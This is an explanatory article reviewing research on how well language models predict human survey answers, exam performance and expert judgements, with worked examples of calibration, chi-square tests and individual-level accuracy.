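A charity choosing between two slogans may need only the average answers. A pollster studying national divisions also needs the spread of answers. A test developer needs the correlations between items, because factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha depend on them. Individual accuracy matters most for "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people.

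### Average answers to new questionnaires

In a 2026 study in *iScience*, Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy had GPT-4 predict how people would answer two questionnaires that nobody had yet filled in. GPT-4 also wrote the questionnaires, The Jerusalem Post reports. It based one on the descriptions of personality disorders in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and the other on an astrology textbook. Then 600 people answered both, along with the Big Five Inventory.

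According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, GPT-4's predictions of the average answers correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the DSM-5 questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrology one. GPT-4 also predicted how strongly the answers to different items would correlate, and these predictions correlated with the human data at 0.74 and 0.69. The questionnaires were not on the internet beforehand, so GPT-4 can't have memorised people's answers to them.

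This is good evidence that a model can predict which statements people will agree with more. But the correlations would have been just as strong if all the predictions had been half a point too high. Some of the predictions are also easy, since one would expect more people to agree with "finds it easy to trust people" than with "often suspects others' motives", two statements from the DSM-5 questionnaire. Asking people to make the same predictions would show how much GPT-4 improves on common sense.

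Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) compared how well AI models and people predict correlations between personality items in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*. They tested specialised networks and general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. All of them did better than the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts.

As Monsa's team warns, accurate predictions of average answers don't make a questionnaire a good test. GPT-4 predicted average answers better for the astrology questionnaire, although its items were less consistent with each other and did not group as expected from astrology. Monsa also told The Jerusalem Post that the results might not hold in other languages and cultures, because models learn mostly from English texts. Within one simulation, some averages can be more accurate than others. In *How Well Do Simulated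 Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, the simulated Spanish respondents came fairly close to real samples on neuroticism but scored lower on extraversion than the real sample used for comparison.

### The answers of particular people

Ahn and colleagues examined predictions for individuals in four public data sets. In most cases, the model received a description of a person, such as their age, education and earlier survey answers, and predicted how that person would answer other questions. The researchers compared its predictions with those of a simple rule that always predicts the average answer other people gave to the same question.

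To measure individual accuracy, they subtracted the human average for each item from both the person's answer and the prediction, then correlated the remainders. The square of that correlation is the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for. In the invented example, it would be zero.

| Data set and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the average | Share of individual differences predicted | Spread compared with people |
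|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 studies with the same pool of participants, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
| Survey of 2,058 people, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| US election survey of 2016, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 0.99 |
| 40 social science experiments, a Qwen model trained on 170 others | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 0.49 |

An accuracy of 100 means perfect agreement, but the definition of accuracy differs between data sets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The simple rule was more accurate than the model in every data set. In three of the four, the model's predictions varied about half to two-thirds as much as people's answers.

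The models did use some information about the individuals, but very little compared with what there was to predict. When Ahn and colleagues assigned GPT-4.1's predictions to the wrong participants, the share fell from 4.4 percent to less than 0.04 percent.

People's answers also change from one occasion to the next, and no model can predict random changes. Participants in the survey of 2,058 people answered some of the questions again about four weeks later. The researchers used these repeated answers to estimate that 61 percent of the variation around the item averages was stable, and so predictable in principle. The 5.3 percent that GPT-4.1-mini predicted is about 9 percent of that stable variation.

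Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions. These question-specific differences accounted for 55 percentage points of the variation, while a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others accounted for 6. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and a description of their age, job and personality is unlikely to reveal this. The model did much better on questions about support for government policies, perhaps because the descriptions contained more relevant information.

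Longer descriptions improved the predictions only slightly. In the 18 studies, GPT-4.1 predicted 0.1 percent of the individual differences without any description, 2.2 percent with demographic facts and 4.4 percent with the full record of earlier answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. A standard regression predicted 9.0 percent from the same records, so GPT-4.1 had not used everything in them. But the regression had the advantage of being trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

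Training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers increased the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but made the predictions worse in two other ways. The correlation between its averages and the human averages fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and it captured less of what was distinctive about each person. Spread alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the training improved the predictions.

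These results explain how two research teams reached opposite conclusions about the same digital twins. Toubia and colleagues, who built the twins, measured how close the predictions came to people's answers. By Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the twins were 89 percent as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers. Always predicting the average answer would have reached 93 percent. Peng and colleagues instead calculated, for each item, the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers. Predicting the average for everyone can't raise this correlation, which was only about 0.2 on average.

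However, the simple rule requires other people's answers to the question, so a researcher with a new question can't use it. A model that comes within three points of the rule without having seen those answers could be quite useful for estimating averages, but it is a poor substitute for asking a particular person.

### Simulated exam candidates

Test developers need hundreds of people to try out new exam questions to find out how hard each one is. Candidates simulated by AI models would be cheaper, but their answers tend to be "too accurate and too uniform", according to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. AI developers train models to give correct answers, and telling a model to answer as a weak student often changes little.

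This matters because exam developers estimate an item's difficulty from how many candidates solve it. In the simplest model they use,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose all candidates have an ability of 0. If 60 percent of human candidates solve an item, its estimated difficulty is about −0.4. If 99 percent of simulated candidates solve it, the estimate is about −4.6, which makes the item look far easier than it is. When nearly everyone solves every item, it is also hard to tell which items are more difficult.

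Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulated candidates fail in realistic ways. They used 15 questions on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school students had answered, and divided the task into five skills, such as simplifying a fraction or borrowing from a whole number. Each simulated candidate received a description of the skills they had mastered. In one version, each skill had a 50 percent chance of being included. In another, each combination of skills appeared as often as the researchers estimated it did among the real students.

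The best results came from Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning.

| Instructions to the model | Correlation with the human order of difficulty | Typical error in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a typical candidate | 0.24 | 6.31 |
| Skills assigned at random | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Skills as common as among the students | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Part of the improvement comes from a weak starting point, since 536 requests for a typical candidate are bound to produce similar answers. The last row also relies on the students' own answers, which a developer with new questions would not have. Assigning skills at random doesn't require those answers and still worked well, at least for a short test with clearly separable skills. A list of skills would be harder to draw up for an essay or a personality questionnaire.

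### Why two measures of similarity can disagree

Experts are even harder to recruit than students. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could stand in for the analysts who monitor organisations' computer networks for attacks. In one part of the study, six analysts answered a survey about AI in their work, and six models answered it as people with the same backgrounds. The study also used published survey results. Overall, the models' answers were consistent with each other but differed systematically from the experts'. The models' answers varied less, clustered near the middle of the scale and understated disagreement.

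Some measures of similarity are barely affected by this kind of mismatch. Suppose 100 experts each rate a problem from 1 to 5, and a model rates the same problem 100 times.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Model | 0 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 |

One way to compare the model's answers with the experts' is pairwise similarity. We take one answer from an expert and one from the model, divide the difference by 4 (the largest possible) and subtract the result from 1. The average over all pairs is 0.77. Two experts have an average similarity of only 0.68, so by this measure the model resembles the experts more than they resemble each other. This happens because a 3, the middle option, is never more than two points away from any answer, so a model that always chooses it can't score below 0.5.

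A chi-square test compares the number of answers in each category instead. For two groups of the same size, the formula is

χ² = Σ (experts − model)² / (experts + model)

Here χ² is 76.7. If both sets of answers came from the same distribution, a value above 9.5 would occur only 5 percent of the time. The test ignores how close the answer options are to each other, so the model's 60 surplus answers in the middle raise χ² a lot, even if they are near misses.

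χ² is a poor measure of how different the groups are, because it also grows with the number of answers. With ten answers on each side in the same proportions, it would be only 7.7, and the difference would not be statistically significant. A chi-square test could miss a large mismatch when there are only six experts, while even a trivial mismatch would be statistically significant with thousands of runs and a large survey. Repeated runs of a model are also not independent respondents. Reporting a distance as well helps. In this example, 60 of the model's 100 answers would have to change for the two rows to match.

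Neither measure shows whether a model can predict what a particular expert will say. To test that, the researcher has to match each prediction with the expert it was made for and calculate the correlation separately for each question.

### Checking simulations against human data

Many researchers check a model's answers against people's in a few studies and then use the model alone in similar ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this heuristic validation and argues that a good match in some studies can't guarantee that the model's answers will be free of systematic error in the next one. The broad claims for Centaur, a model trained on psychological experiments, rest on the same kind of reasoning.

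One reason is memorisation. If the model has read about the experiments used for the check but not about the new one, the check will make it look more accurate than it is. In a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one had tested predictions for new scenarios. Another reason is that models don't always generalise as people do. A person who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one, but a model may define it well and still be bad at recognising examples.

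Even small errors can distort a result if they differ between groups. Suppose supporters of one party give an average of $20 to charity and supporters of another give $16, while a model predicts $22 and $14. If the groups are equally large, the predicted overall average is correct at $18, but the predicted difference between the parties is $8 instead of $4. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model classified 90 percent of cases correctly, yet the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from its answers contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

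Replacing people with a model therefore requires assuming that the model did not see the relevant scenarios in training and that its errors do not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Researchers can satisfy the first assumption by using a model with published training data or a study newer than the model. The second is much harder to establish, and Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident of it would have little need for the simulation.

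A researcher who only wants to know how accurate a model is can get around memorisation. Manning and Horton varied the rules of a game to list all the scenarios they were interested in, then collected human answers for a random sample. They used part of the sample to choose the best prompts and the rest to measure accuracy. Because the sample was random, the result applied to the whole list even if the model had memorised some of it.

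Statistical calibration keeps some human participants in the study and uses them to correct the model. One version estimates an average as follows:

estimate = H − λ × (M₁ − M₂)

H is the average answer of the human participants, M₁ is the model's average prediction for those people, and M₂ is its average prediction for a much larger group. The weight λ determines how much the predictions count, and at zero they don't count at all. Suppose 200 people give an average answer of 3.4, and the model predicts 3.0 for them and 3.1 for 10,000 others. If λ is 1, the estimate is 3.4 − (3.0 − 3.1) = 3.5. The model's predictions for the 200 people are 0.4 too low, but if they are equally low for the larger group, the error cancels. The estimate is then 0.1 higher than the 200 people's average because they probably gave slightly lower answers than the larger group would have.

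Calibration doesn't require an accurate model, but the 200 people and the larger group must come from the same population, or the researcher must be able to correct for known differences. The model must not have been trained on either group, and there must be enough human answers to estimate its error. Even then, the estimate is right only on average over many possible samples, so the estimate from any one sample can be off.

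How much the predictions help depends on how well they distinguish individuals. With a very large second group and the best choice of λ, the 200 people are worth about

200 / (1 − r²)

people, where r is the correlation between their answers and the model's predictions. If r is 0.7, they are worth 392, but if it is 0.3, only 220. At the 4 to 5 percent that Ahn and colleagues found in two of their data sets, the figure would be about 210. Weak individual accuracy therefore limits what a calibrated model can add even when the researcher only wants an average.

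Results from real studies are similar. Hullman and colleagues describe one that added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. That gain may be worthwhile in an expensive medical study, but in a cheap online survey it would be simpler to recruit a few more people.

### Trying out studies on a model first

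Defenders of simulated respondents often suggest a more modest use, in which researchers try out versions of a study on a model and then test the most promising one on people. A trial run might reveal confusing instructions or a question that leads to the wrong follow-up. It can also compare dozens of designs, whereas a pilot with a handful of human participants often picks the wrong one by chance. The model's errors do less damage in this use because the final result comes from people. Giarimpampa and colleagues also recommend models for piloting surveys and generating hypotheses, but not for replacing experts.

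This case is reasonable, but it assumes that the model can distinguish promising designs from poor ones. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, cited by Hullman and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people. They also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a useless design would be about as likely as a good one to produce a significant result. Out of 100 designs, 10 of which work, the model would produce significant results for about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't.

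Ranking designs by the size of the simulated effect is more promising. In two large comparisons, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, although the models tended to overestimate the effects. Many effects in social science are small, and small effects remain difficult to predict. In another set of experiments, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

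If the model ranks a good study design low, researchers may never test it on people and so never notice the mistake. They could test a few low-ranked designs as well, to find out how often the model makes this mistake. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how they used models to choose their studies, along with the human results. Other researchers in the field could then judge how far to trust such rankings.
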